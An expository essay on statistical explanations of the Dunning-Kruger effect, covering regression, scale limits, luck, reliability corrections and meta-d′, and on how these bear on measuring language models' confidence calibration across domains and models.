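Krueger and Mueller (2002) were the first to publish the statistical objection, in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* They attributed Kruger and Dunning's results to regression and the better-than-average effect, people's general tendency to place themselves above the middle of the group. (Joachim Krueger is not the Justin Kruger of the Dunning-Kruger effect.)

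Suppose everyone's self-placement rises by only 0.2 percentile points for each point of true rank. The bottom quartile has an average true rank of 12.5 and the top quartile one of 87.5. Their errors then depend on how highly the group as a whole places itself:

| Average self-placement of the group | Bottom quartile's estimate | Error | Top quartile's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no bias) | 42.5 | +30 | 57.5 | −30 |
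| 65 (optimistic) | 57.5 | +45 | 72.5 | −15 |
| 35 (pessimistic) | 27.5 | +15 | 42.5 | −45 |

The optimistic row looks much like Kruger and Dunning's charts, with huge errors at the bottom and modest ones at the top, even though everyone in it judges themselves by the same rule. In Krueger and Mueller's replication, the errors were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either regression to the mean or the better-than-average effect. None of the psychological variables they tested explained the pattern.

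The pessimistic row corresponds to the difficult tasks in Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006), on which top performers misjudged their own standing more than low performers did. Their noise-plus-bias model is a more precise version of Krueger and Mueller's idea. In this model, everyone is about equally poor at judging their own standing, and the difficulty of the task raises or lowers everyone's estimates together.

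Random errors in self-estimates don't flatten the line by themselves, because they go both ways at every level of skill. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, simulated 1,000 people whose skill had a standard deviation of 15 and who misjudged it by random amounts with a standard deviation of 30, and the trend line hardly moved. It flattened when the simulated people pulled their estimates towards the average, as a sensible person with little evidence about their own ability would. When Greenberg and Cobeta also added a constant amount of optimism, the simulation reproduced the trend in their real data from 1,817 Americans who estimated their own IQ percentile.

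Greenberg and Cobeta call an effect "fake" if it comes from a test that is noisy, or too easy or too hard to separate people. They call it "real" if people truly place themselves too close to the average, even when doing so is rational. The distinction is useful for models too. A model that states 95% confidence on nearly everything does overrate itself more where it is weaker, and a longer test will confirm this. But the pattern doesn't require the model to be worse at judging its own answers in weak domains, since a script that printed "95%" after every answer would produce it too.

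For models, flatness is probably the largest of the three sources. Dai and Wang found that models mostly repeat a few confidence values, which limits how much their average confidence can change with accuracy. General optimism then sets the height of the line. Michael and colleagues' models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. If the slope b were 0.3 around those averages, the gap would be 29 points at 50% accuracy and −2 points at 95%. The same straight line would make high scorers look well calibrated and low scorers look very overconfident.

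Optimism raises every gap by the same amount, so it does not change the slope. A model that always states 40% confidence and scores between 50% and 90% also has a gap slope of −1, even though it is underconfident at every score. A paper that reports only the slope or the correlation has therefore not shown that any model is overconfident.

### The ends of the scale

Confidence can't go above 100%, so it can exceed accuracy by at most 0.05 when accuracy is 0.95, but by up to 0.70 when accuracy is 0.30. The largest possible gap is 1 − AP, which falls with a slope of −1 as accuracy rises. A model that picks the option it assigns the highest probability out of four also has no good reason to state less than 25% confidence, so when its accuracy is near chance, nearly all its errors in confidence will be overestimates.

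Limits like these can make uniform overconfidence look like the Dunning-Kruger effect. Suppose a model overestimates its accuracy by 20 points in every domain, unless the limit prevents it. Where it is 60% accurate, its estimate is 80%, which is 20 points too high. Where it is 95% accurate, adding 20 points would give 115%, so its estimate is capped at 100%, which is only 5 points too high.

Psychologists have debated a related point since 2008, when Krajč and Ortmann noted that students in the bottom quartile can misplace themselves only upwards and those in the top quartile only downwards. They added that students at selective universities may bunch at the low end of the ability range, which would make the errors there worse. According to Feld and colleagues, Schlösser and colleagues replied that even if they did, the argument would explain only a small part of the effect.

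Magnus and Peresetsky built their whole explanation on the limits of the scale. They used the predictions of 665 economics students in Moscow, who guessed their grade out of 100 halfway through a statistics exam. Students who came within three points earned a bonus point, and 97% made a guess. The model has three steps:

1. Start from the student's actual grade and add a random error that averages zero. (The researchers first shifted each year's predictions so that their average matched the average grade.)
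2. If the result falls between 0 and 100, it is the student's prediction.
3. If it falls outside, replace it with a random value inside the range, because no student, however weak or brilliant, predicts exactly 0 or 100.

Statisticians call this a censored regression, or tobit model. It assumes no psychological bias that depends on skill, yet it still produces the familiar curve, in which weak students overestimate their scores and strong students underestimate theirs. After some refitting, the curve matched the students' average predictions almost perfectly. Magnus and Peresetsky conclude that the effect is a statistical artefact, meaning that the method produces it.

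The refitting weakens that conclusion. When Magnus and Peresetsky estimated the random error from the individual predictions, they got a standard deviation of about 12.7 points, close to the actual spread of the students' errors (13.0). The resulting curve fitted weak students well but strong ones less well. To get the near-perfect fit, they chose the parameters that best matched the average curve, which raised the standard deviation to 29.6 points, more than twice the actual spread. A simpler version with fixed limits gave an estimate of 12.5 points. With an error of that size, the floor at 0 raises the expected prediction of a student who scores 20 by only about 0.3 points. The ends of the scale clearly can bend the curve, but in this class they seem too far away to explain most of the bend.

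Language models often state 95% or 100% confidence, which is at or near the top of the scale. One check for the effect of this limit is to convert average confidence and accuracy to odds, which have no upper limit. A model that is 60% accurate and 80% confident overstates its odds by a factor of 2.7 (from 1.5 to 4). One that is 95% accurate and 99% confident overstates them by a factor of 5.2 (from 19 to 99). The first model is more overconfident in percentage points (20 against 4), but the second is more overconfident in odds. If a result changes direction like this, the researcher should report both versions. The check doesn't work when average confidence is exactly 100%, because the odds are then infinite.

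### Repeated runs treated as participants

The arithmetic does the most harm when researchers run one model many times and treat each run as a participant. All the runs have the same true ability, so differences between their scores are pure luck. Let the luck have standard deviation σe, and let average confidence vary between runs with standard deviation σu, independently of the luck. The gap on each run is a constant plus u − e, and its correlation with the score is

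−σe / √(σe² + σu²)

Suppose scores and confidence vary independently across runs of equal skill, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.02. Overconfidence, measured as confidence minus score, then has a correlation of −0.93 with score, and the slope is exactly −1. A plot of these runs would appear to show a strong Dunning-Kruger effect even though the runs don't differ in skill.

If the model's confidence partly tracks its luck, with a correlation of 0.5 between u and e, the result only moves to −0.92. Asking more questions doesn't help much either, because it shrinks the random variation in both scores and confidence, and the formula depends only on the ratio of the two. Adding runs makes the problem worse, because a false correlation becomes more statistically significant as the sample grows.

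Personas and prompt wordings are a less extreme case, because some may really lower a model's accuracy. But if ten paraphrases of an instruction change the true accuracy by one or two points and luck changes the score by five, luck determines nearly all of the ranking. Researchers can test for this by running each wording several times and checking whether the same ones score low again.

### Remedies and their limits

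The simplest way to remove the effect of luck is to split each domain's questions at random into two sets, A and B. The researcher ranks the domains by accuracy on set A and calculates the gap on set B. Luck on one set is independent of luck on the other, so a well-calibrated model now shows a slope of zero. For repeated runs, the false effect disappears.

Splitting pulls the slope towards zero, because luck in set A adds noise to the ranking. The slope's expected value is (β − 1)λ. Krueger and Mueller used two tests in this way and found no Dunning-Kruger effect. Feld and colleagues suggest that those tests may have been too unreliable to show one, since scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.17 for the difficult test and 0.56 for the easy one.

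Dividing by the relationship between the two sets removes this second bias:

slope = Cov(gap on B, accuracy on A) / Cov(accuracy on B, accuracy on A)

Economists call accuracy on set A an instrumental variable. Feld and colleagues used the method on 67 economics students at Maastricht who had predicted an exam grade four weeks ahead, with their first-year grade average as the second measure. An ordinary regression gave a slope of −0.77, and the corrected one was −0.60. By the published equation, a student at the 10th percentile of skill was still about 1.8 grade points too optimistic on a ten-point scale, while one at the 90th was 0.2 too pessimistic. (The paper's text gives 1.41 for the weaker student, which doesn't follow from its own coefficients.)

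Randomly splitting a language model's questions into two halves is easy, and its only drawback is less precise estimates. But the split removes only the effect of luck. If one domain has a faulty answer key or a script that can't read the replies, measured accuracy will be lower in both halves and the false gap will remain. The gap will also remain if it comes from confidence that stays about the same whatever the accuracy.

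A second remedy is to regress PP on AP and report b with its margin of error. This gives the same information as the gap slope but is harder to misread. A b of 1 would mean "no effect", and readers can see at once whether confidence barely rises with AP or rises almost as fast. Luck still biases b downwards, to βλ.

If the line relating self-estimates to scores is equally flat at every level, that alone produces the quartile pattern. If low scorers have some special problem, the line should be flatter at the bottom than at the top. In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) looked for such a curve in samples of 425 and 317 adults, who had to invent unusual uses for objects such as bricks. When they compared quartiles in the traditional way, they found the Dunning-Kruger effect in every condition. Tests for a curve and for more scattered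 estimates among low scorers did not consistently support it. Even a curve would need careful interpretation, because the floor and ceiling of a scale also bend the line.

Errors-in-variables models, the third remedy, estimate how much luck the scores contain and correct for it. The simplest version divides b by the reliability. Ehrlinger and colleagues did this for 124 psychology students who guessed their score out of 40 on a course exam. As the reliability, they used the correlation between scores on that exam and a second one, which was 0.50. The correction reduced the bottom quartile's overestimate from 8.4 points to 7.2, so they concluded that luck explained very little.

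Ehrlinger and colleagues describe dividing the slope of estimated score on actual score by reliability, which is the right correction for that slope. Feld and colleagues object that the division makes the bias worse, which is true if the slope is the gap's. The 7.2 has a different problem, because it applies to a student whose true level is 22.2, the bottom quartile's average score. With a reliability of 0.50 and a class average of 28.5, a group picked for scoring 22.2 has an average true level of about 25.4. These students guessed 30.4, about 5 points above their true level. By the same rough calculation, the top quartile guessed about 1 point too high. The difference between the two groups' errors shrinks from 10 points to 4, so luck seems to have produced more than half of it. The effect doesn't vanish, though, and luck's share may be smaller than this, because two exams five weeks apart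 on different material probably understate the reliability.

The last remedy is to simulate a case in which the effect is absent and run the planned analysis on it. For a test within one model, the steps are:

1. Give each simulated domain a true accuracy, with a realistic spread.
2. Set the model's confidence to that accuracy plus the same constant in every domain.
3. Round and cap the confidence figures in the way the real model does.
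4. Draw right and wrong answers at random, with the real number of questions per domain.
5. Calculate the gap, its slope and its correlation with accuracy, and repeat several thousand times.

The real result must differ from these simulated results, not just from zero. If confidence equals true accuracy in every domain, the expected correlation between gap and score is −√(1 − λ). In the earlier example, that is −0.60 with 20 questions per domain and −0.10 with 1,000. With 37 domains, a correlation of −0.60 would be highly significant in a standard test against zero.

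Shuffling a model's confidence figures among its domains is a quick way to create a null case, but it simulates a model whose confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. Such a model has a gap slope of about −1. A real model with b = 0.5 would look better than that null and still be much more overconfident in its weak domains. The shuffle is a good test of a different question, whether confidence carries any information about accuracy.

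### A reversed result for people

Dawson and de Meza (2026) go further than earlier critics in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, which *Psychological Review* accepted in May 2026. They analysed replication datasets covering thousands of people, using a model that allows for randomness in both test scores and people's predictions of them. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, they found that overconfidence was general and was greatest among the most able people.

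Dawson and de Meza explain this with a signalling theory. Great self-belief leads to bad decisions, but able people suffer less from them and gain more from being seen as able. Overconfidence is therefore a reliable sign of ability, because it would do the less able more harm than good. The theory concerns human evolution, and no part of it obviously applies to language models.

Dawson and de Meza's reversal, in which the most able people are the most overconfident, requires β to be greater than 1, meaning that self-estimates rise faster than ability. Correcting for luck produces such a slope only if the observed slope b is larger than the reliability λ. The corrected slope was about 0.4 in the psychology exam, where b was about 0.2, and also 0.4 in Feld and colleagues' study, so both were far below 1. Random noise in the predictions doesn't change the slope in an ordinary regression, so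 the reversal must come from differences in the data or from how they model the predictions. Other researchers will want to know which before they give up the older result.

There is little basis for such a dispute when a language model is measured well. With 1,000 questions per domain and a reliability of 0.99, a b of 0.20 is still 0.20 after correcting for measurement error.

### Dunning's replies

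Dunning and his colleagues have responded several times to the claim that the effect is an artefact. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, a response to McIntosh and Della Sala, Dunning (2022) cites Feld and colleagues' study of students and Ehrlinger and colleagues' reliability corrections as evidence that the effect survives once researchers account for luck. He also cites Jansen and colleagues' rational model, which fitted people's self-estimates best when it assumed that poor performers are worse at judging their answers.

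McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, accept that avoiding double dipping shrinks the pattern but doesn't remove it. But they point out that any two imperfectly correlated measures show regression, even if both are measured without error. Height and weight show it, for example, and nobody takes this as evidence that light people have a problem with their height. They consider the pattern strong, but not evidence for the dual burden, Kruger and Dunning's idea that lacking a skill also stops people from seeing that they lack it.

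Dunning offers other evidence that doesn't depend on regression slopes. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed the test. Only three of those realised it before watching a video of themselves, and 17 did afterwards. Flat confidence can explain the first figure, because if nearly everyone in a class expects to pass, nearly everyone who fails will be surprised. It explains the second less easily, because 19 students watched their own attempt and still didn't realise they had failed. But without the same figures for the students who passed, it is hard to tell whether those who failed were worse judges of their own performance.

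Dunning also argues that the pattern exists whatever its cause: "the effect is still real; the quarrel is merely over what produces it." On a large obstetrics course, students who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average, and that misjudgement could affect how they practise medicine. The argument is right when the cause is flat confidence, and it applies equally to a model that states 95% on everything. It is less convincing when the cause is luck, because a student who knows her own level and has a bad day has overestimated one exam grade but has no mistaken view of her ability that could affect her practice.

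The two sides come closest to agreeing on misconceptions. Dunning describes a study by Williams, Dunning and Kruger (2013) that asked people what £100 would grow to in 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year. The answer is £265. People who wrongly believed that money grows in a straight line answered £200 and were quite confident, while people without a firm theory were more aware that they didn't know. McIntosh and Della Sala agree that using the wrong rule, believing it is right, can cause genuine overconfidence. A language model that gives the same wrong answer every time is much like the people who answered £200. Neither a longer test nor a corrected slope will show whether a misconception is why its confidence stays high.

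## Testing whether weaker performers judge their own answers worse

Kruger and Dunning's dual burden is the claim that people who lack a skill are also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The overconfidence gap can't test this claim because it compares only averages. A researcher has to look at individual answers to find out why a low scorer's confidence stays high.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and state 80% confidence on average, so both are overconfident by 20 points. Model G's confidence is 90% on every right answer and 65% on every wrong one, while model H's is 80% on every answer. Someone using G can discard every answer with confidence below 70% and keep only correct ones, but H's confidence can't be used to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

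A gap that widens as accuracy falls doesn't show the deficit either, because flat confidence like H's is enough to produce one.

### Inferring insight from total scores

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, asked whether low scorers' overestimates require such a deficit, or whether sensible reasoning from prior beliefs is enough. They wrote a mathematical model of how a person estimates her own score:

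1. Before the test, she has a rough belief about her ability, θ, and about the difficulty of each question, β. She is unsure of both, so each belief is a bell curve and not a single number.
2. On a question with N options, she expects to be right with probability P = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). Here g = 1/N is the chance of a lucky guess. With five options and a question that matches her ability, P is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.
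3. After answering, she forms an opinion on whether she was right, and this opinion is mistaken with probability ε. The chance that she believes she was right is therefore (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P).
4. She combines these opinions with her prior belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, and turns the result into an expected score.

Even when ε is 0, the simulated low scorers overestimate themselves somewhat, because a short test only partly overrides their prior beliefs. A more optimistic prior raises everyone's estimate. A larger ε flattens the line that relates estimated scores to actual ones. When ε reaches 0.5, a test taker's opinions of her answers are no better than chance, so her score has no influence on her estimate.

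Jansen and colleagues compared two variants. In one, ε is the same for everybody, so weak performers judge their answers as well as strong ones do. The other expresses the dual burden by letting ε fall as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)

Both variants predict that low scorers overestimate themselves, but a falling ε makes the line flatter among low scorers than among high scorers. The variants differ most at extreme scores, which few people get. When the researchers averaged their data by quartile, as earlier studies had done, the two variants fitted about equally well.

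Telling them apart takes a very large sample. Using pilot data from 250 people per test, Jansen and colleagues calculated that with 4,000 participants, 85% of simulated grammar studies and 82% of simulated logic studies would support the falling ε. They then recruited nearly that many people online for each test and gave them Kruger and Dunning's own questions, or the closest versions they could obtain. On average, people got 10.2 of 20 grammar questions right and estimated that they had got 12.5 right. On the logic test, they got 9.5 right and estimated 10.9.

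| Test | People analysed | BIC, constant ε | BIC, falling ε | Fitted constant ε | Fitted falling ε, from a score of 0 to a score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3,515 | 19,303 | 19,274 | 0.40 | 0.45 to 0.35 |
| Logic | 3,543 | 19,847 | 19,798 | 0.45 | 0.50 to 0.35 |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each extra parameter, so lower is better. Statisticians usually treat a difference above 10 as very strong evidence. The differences here are 29 and 49, which clearly favor the model with a falling ε.

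The model with the falling ε predicts only slightly better, though. Based on the published sums of squared errors, the typical error in predicting a person's grammar estimate was 3.76 questions with the constant ε and 3.74 with the falling one. Under the fitted values, someone who got 5 grammar questions right misjudges about 43% of her answers, and someone who got 15 right misjudges about 38%.

A more serious limitation is that participants in these studies never judged individual answers. Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from the bend in the line, but other factors can also bend it. They acknowledge that the certainty of people's prior beliefs affects the slope in much the same way as ε. Luck may also bend it. Someone guessing among five options gets 4 of 20 right on average, so people who score 2 and 6 may be equally unskilled. They would then give the same estimate, and the line would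 be flat at the bottom even if everyone had equal insight.

### Rating every answer

McIntosh and colleagues directly measured how well people judged their own answers. Their 151 participants, all current or former university students, solved puzzles by choosing which of two pieces completed a grid of shapes. A block of 48 puzzles measured skill. In a separate block of 90, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their rank and score. Using separate blocks kept luck in the skill measure from creating a false pattern.

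The analysis uses two quantities from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells two kinds of thing apart. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person distinguishes the correct piece from the wrong one. It is 0 for someone guessing at random, about 1.35 for someone right 75% of the time, and about 2.6 for someone right 90% of the time.

Meta-d′ measures how well a participant's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ at which a person with perfect access to the evidence behind her answers would give ratings that separate them equally well. If a participant has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, his confidence reflects only part of the evidence he used to answer. The ratio meta-d′/d′, here 0.5, is his metacognitive efficiency.

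Weaker participants had lower meta-d′ (its rank correlation with d′ was 0.66), so they were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their efficiency was no lower (its correlation with d′ was −0.13, 95% interval −0.29 to 0.05). They had less evidence to go on but used it about as well as stronger participants did. They were also less confident overall, about as confident as top performers were in their wrong answers.

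The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern still appeared. Skill correlated −0.57 with errors in estimated rank and −0.43 with errors in estimated score. McIntosh and colleagues used path analysis to divide each correlation among the routes that could produce it. For rank, the route through test performance contributed −0.68, while the routes through insight and confidence together contributed +0.14, slightly weakening the pattern. For scores, the figures were −0.45 and +0.15. The researchers concluded that their results refute the dual burden.

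The path analysis is weaker evidence than the efficiency result. Estimation error is a person's estimate minus their performance score, so the path through performance is almost certain to be strong. If poor insight keeps estimates close to some default guess, weak performers will also overestimate themselves while strong performers underestimate themselves. Testing for a single effect across everyone may average these opposite errors and show almost no effect of insight.

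### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a deficit. Jansen and colleagues' ε, the rate at which people misjudge their answers, corresponds more closely to meta-d′ than to efficiency, and McIntosh and colleagues also found that weak performers had lower meta-d′. Both studies therefore support the basic claim that low performers are less able to tell which of their answers are right.

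The studies disagree about why weaker performers judge their own answers worse. Someone who chooses between two shapes at random has no evidence about which choices were correct, so they will judge their answers poorly even if they are good at using evidence. McIntosh and colleagues accept the dual burden account only if weak performers also make worse use of the evidence they have. Jansen and colleagues' model can't distinguish having little evidence from using it badly.

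The type of task may also matter. Someone who can't find the pattern in a puzzle often knows that she is guessing, but someone who has learned a false grammar rule may be sure of the answer it gives. In the conference poster *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien, 2026), 383 undergraduates judged each of their answers on a 20-question English test. Low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. The weakest puzzle solvers also rated their right and wrong answers similarly, but at only about 2.3 on the four-point scale.

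### Looking for unequal errors and a curve

Most studies of people collect an overall self-estimate rather than a confidence rating for each answer. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) proposed two tests for such data and tried them on 929 people who had rated their own intelligence and taken a reasoning test. Both tests start by fitting a straight line that predicts self-estimates from scores.

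One is the Glejser test, which checks for unequal error variance. If less able people know less about their ability, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the line. The test checks whether people's distance from the line, in either direction, shrinks as scores rise. The correlation between distance and score was −0.05, close to zero. The other test looks for curvature, as Jansen and colleagues later did, and here the relation was almost perfectly straight. Gignac and Zajenkowski concluded that any real effect may be much smaller than earlier reports suggested.

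Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects to how they converted people's ratings of their own intelligence into IQ points. People had marked one of 25 boxes running from low to high intelligence, and the researchers assigned the boxes IQs in equal steps from 40 to 160. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only 1% of people exceed. Hiller thinks that someone who ticks it more likely means "better than about 80% of people", an IQ of about 112. The conversion would then exaggerate the errors of able people and hide a real difference in how accurately weaker and stronger performers judge themselves.

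Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, largely avoided this problem by showing 281 participants the bell curve of IQ scores and asking them to place themselves on it. The traditional analysis showed a Dunning-Kruger effect for general, verbal and spatial intelligence. Gignac and Zajenkowski's tests gave some support for the effect, but only for verbal intelligence.

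These null results don't rule out a small curve. Jansen and colleagues calculated that it takes thousands of people to reliably detect a curve like the one they found. The Glejser test has a different weakness, because scatter isn't the same as lack of insight. If every weak performer rated himself "average", the ratings would hardly scatter, even though none reflected the person's ability. A language model that always states 95% confidence would pass the test for the same reason.

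A test of second-order confidence is also ambiguous. In *Unskilled and unaware* (Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), 653 students estimated their quiz score and then rated how sure they were of that estimate. Students in the bottom quarter were more sure of their estimates the further off those estimates were, while students in the top quarter were less sure. The researchers interpreted this as support for Kruger and Dunning, but students in every quarter were also more sure of higher estimates, and that tendency could produce both results. Nearly everyone in the bottom quarter overestimated, so a higher estimate there was usually less accurate. The average student in the top quarter guessed slightly too low, so a higher estimate there was often more accurate.

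### Measuring discrimination in a language model

A language model can give a confidence figure for each of thousands of answers, so researchers don't have to infer from totals how well it judges its own answers. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

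For example, suppose a model states 95%, 90% and 80% confidence in three right answers and 85% and 60% in two wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them (the exception is 80% against 85%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Models G and H from the start of this section have identical gaps, but G has an AUROC of 1 and H has an AUROC of 0.5.

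General overconfidence doesn't affect AUROC, because adding ten points to every confidence figure leaves it unchanged, provided no figure hits the top of the scale. But, as *The future of metacognition research* points out, AUROC does change with performance on the task. Suppose an ideal judge, whose confidence reflects all the evidence behind each answer, is working on two-option questions. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, its AUROC is about 0.58 when it gets 60% of answers right, 0.71 at 75% and 0.86 at 90%. A model with no deficit in judging its own answers would therefore also have a lower AUROC in a weak domain.

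The mix of easy and hard questions can have as large an effect. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a 70% chance of being right on every history question. In geography, it has a 95% chance on half the questions and a 45% chance on the rest, which also averages 70%. The model's judgement is equally good in both subjects, but its AUROC is 0.50 in history, where it states 70% on every question, and 0.80 in geography, where it only has to recognise which questions are hard.

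*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) indicates how much difficulty alone can explain. In a shape-sorting task, the AUROC for predicting whether an answer was right was 0.91 using how clear-cut the item was, 0.82 using confidence taken from the answer probabilities, and 0.92 using both. Among items of similar difficulty, confidence still predicted which answers were right, but it added little.

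The ratio meta-d′/d′ corrects for performance, but it requires questions with two options. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a method for converting multiple-choice questions to two options. The simplest conversion keeps the right answer and one distractor. Rahnev's *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* examines another correction, which divides the AUROC by the value that signal detection theory predicts for that level of performance. Neither correction is perfect, since recent work suggests that even meta-d′/d′ depends somewhat on d′.

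### What would show a competence-linked deficit

Lower efficiency in the domains where a model scores lower would support the intra-participant version. The researcher should measure accuracy on one half of each domain's questions and efficiency on the other half, so that luck on particular questions doesn't create a correlation between the two. The domains should also have a similar spread of difficulty, judged by how other models do on the same questions. If AUROC falls with accuracy but efficiency doesn't, the model has less evidence in its weak domains but uses it equally well, as the puzzle solvers did.

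For the inter-participant version to hold, weaker models would need to have lower efficiency than stronger ones on the same questions. But the same questions aren't equally hard for every model. A strong model may fail only on subtle questions, while a weak model also fails on obvious ones, where errors are easier to flag as doubtful. Comparing the models separately on easy, medium and hard questions helps with this, as does comparing models of different sizes within a family.

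Either result would suggest poorer judgement but wouldn't show its cause. One cause could be that a model's confidence follows the consistency of its answers rather than their accuracy, as Yax and colleagues observed on unfamiliar topics. This would lower efficiency wherever the model repeats the same mistakes.

### Discrimination across domains

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the largest study of domains so far, found no sign that models judge their own answers worse in the domains where they are less accurate. Cacioli asked 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions each, divided equally among six subject groups, and had them state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Average AUROC was highest on applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.75), where models were least accurate (83%), and lowest on natural science and formal reasoning (both about 0.66).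 Within models, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.01.

That figure is less conclusive than it looks, because a typical model made only about 20 errors in each subject group and the 95% intervals for AUROC were typically 0.20 wide. When Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves, a model's pattern across the six groups in one half correlated at only 0.16 with its pattern in the other. Even with this much noise, a strong link between accuracy and AUROC would probably have been visible, but a moderate one might not have been.

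*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) used far more questions and corrected for performance. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium judged whether a sentence was positive or negative (20,000 sentences), whether it came from speech or writing (10,000), and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it (10,000). They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across models and tasks, AUROC closely followed d′ (rank correlation 0.9), so judging by AUROC alone, models would seem to judge themselves worse on tasks they do badly.

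After the correction, most of that pattern disappeared. Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, and for GPT-5 and DeepSeek it didn't differ significantly between tasks. Mistral may be an exception. Its efficiency on sentiment, its easiest task, differed from its efficiency on the other two by 0.13 and 0.20, and the other published differences imply that it was most efficient on sentiment. That would fit a model judging its own answers worse on tasks it does worse on, but three tasks are too few to establish such a link.

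### Discrimination in weaker and stronger models

The error counts in Cacioli's atlas also permit a comparison between models. Across all 33, accuracy and AUROC have a rank correlation of about 0.77, so weaker models were generally worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. A few examples show how loose the relation is near the top:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 0.81 |
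| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 0.65 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 88% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79% | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39% | 0.50 |

Some of this correlation is the ordinary effect of accuracy on AUROC. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 3 27B both fall about 0.2 short of the ideal judge's AUROC, even though one is much more accurate. That ideal is for two-option questions, so it is only a rough standard for four-option ones. The models also aren't independent, since four of the six least accurate belong to Google's Gemma 3 family. Wrong answer keys, however, weaken this correlation. When a model is marked wrong on only 5% of questions, a good share of those answers may actually be correct, and the model's high confidence in them unfairly lowers its AUROC.

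A stronger model can have a higher AUROC than its predecessor on the same questions without being much better at doubting its mistakes. Gemma 4 31B had an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B, mainly because it correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older model had confidently got wrong. On the rest, its confidence was less than 3 points lower. Claude Opus 4.5 had a smaller gain over Opus 4.1, from 0.71 to 0.80, but its judgement did improve, because average confidence fell by 8 points on questions that Opus 4.1 had confidently got wrong and Opus 4.5 still got wrong.

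Studies that correct for performance, or use another measure, don't show a consistent advantage for stronger models. In Servajean and Servajean, GPT-5 was by far the best at spotting a deleted "the" and had the highest efficiency on that task, though the differences were too uncertain to be meaningful. DeepSeek was the best at telling speech from writing but had the lowest efficiency.

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest AUROC on a medical benchmark (0.92), but the smaller GPT-4.1 nano (0.87) scored higher than GPT-4.1 mini (0.79). These figures are imprecise because each model was tested on only 108 questions. The paper gives no AUROC for GPT-5.5, the newest model in the comparison. AUROC can't be calculated for a model that makes no errors, and the paper notes that stronger models need a harder test.

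*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on open-ended factual questions. Meta-d′ doesn't apply to these questions because the model isn't choosing between two options. Cacioli instead measured how informative a model's confidence is by the fraction of uncertainty about whether an answer is right that is removed by knowing the model's token probabilities. On one question set, the least accurate model had the most informative confidence (0.30) and the most accurate had the least (0.15), the opposite of what we would expect if weaker performers judged their own answers worse. On another set, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was zero.

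An earlier version of that paper had reported a perfect inverse ranking, but its scoring script marked many correct answers wrong when they appeared inside a longer sentence, and it did this more often for some models than for others. For one model, the script rejected 53% of the answers that human judges accepted. Rescoring raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 13 points and moved its confidence from the most informative of the four models to the third. A test of whether weaker models judge their own answers worse needs every answer to be scored correctly, because a scoring error changes both a model's measured accuracy and how well it appears to judge its own answers.

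## The study of code models on 37 programming languages

In October 2025, Mukul Singh, Somya Chatterjee, Arjun Radhakrishna and Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft tested for the effect in programming, both within one model and between models. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* reports that models overrate themselves more in rare programming languages, and that weaker models overrate themselves more than stronger ones. The conclusion about rare languages may well be right, but the paper's correlation tables don't measure the overconfidence gap. Its figures for the comparison between models also can't have come from six models.

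### 29,321 questions built from a collection of programs

Programming languages are a sensible choice of domain because a model sees far more code in some of them than in others. The Microsoft team started from *CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 13.9 million programs that people submitted as solutions to 4,053 problems on two websites, AIZU and AtCoder. The websites run each program on test cases and accept or reject it. The programs are in 55 languages, but 95% of the programs are in C++, Python, Java, C, Ruby or C#.

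From this material the Microsoft team made multiple-choice questions of four types, on generating code, understanding it, its syntax and repairing it. The appendix gives the number for each language:

| Questions per language | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 languages, including Python, Java, C++, COBOL, Fortran, Perl and Haskell |
| 700 to 999 | Visual Basic (987), C (897), Objective-C (727) |
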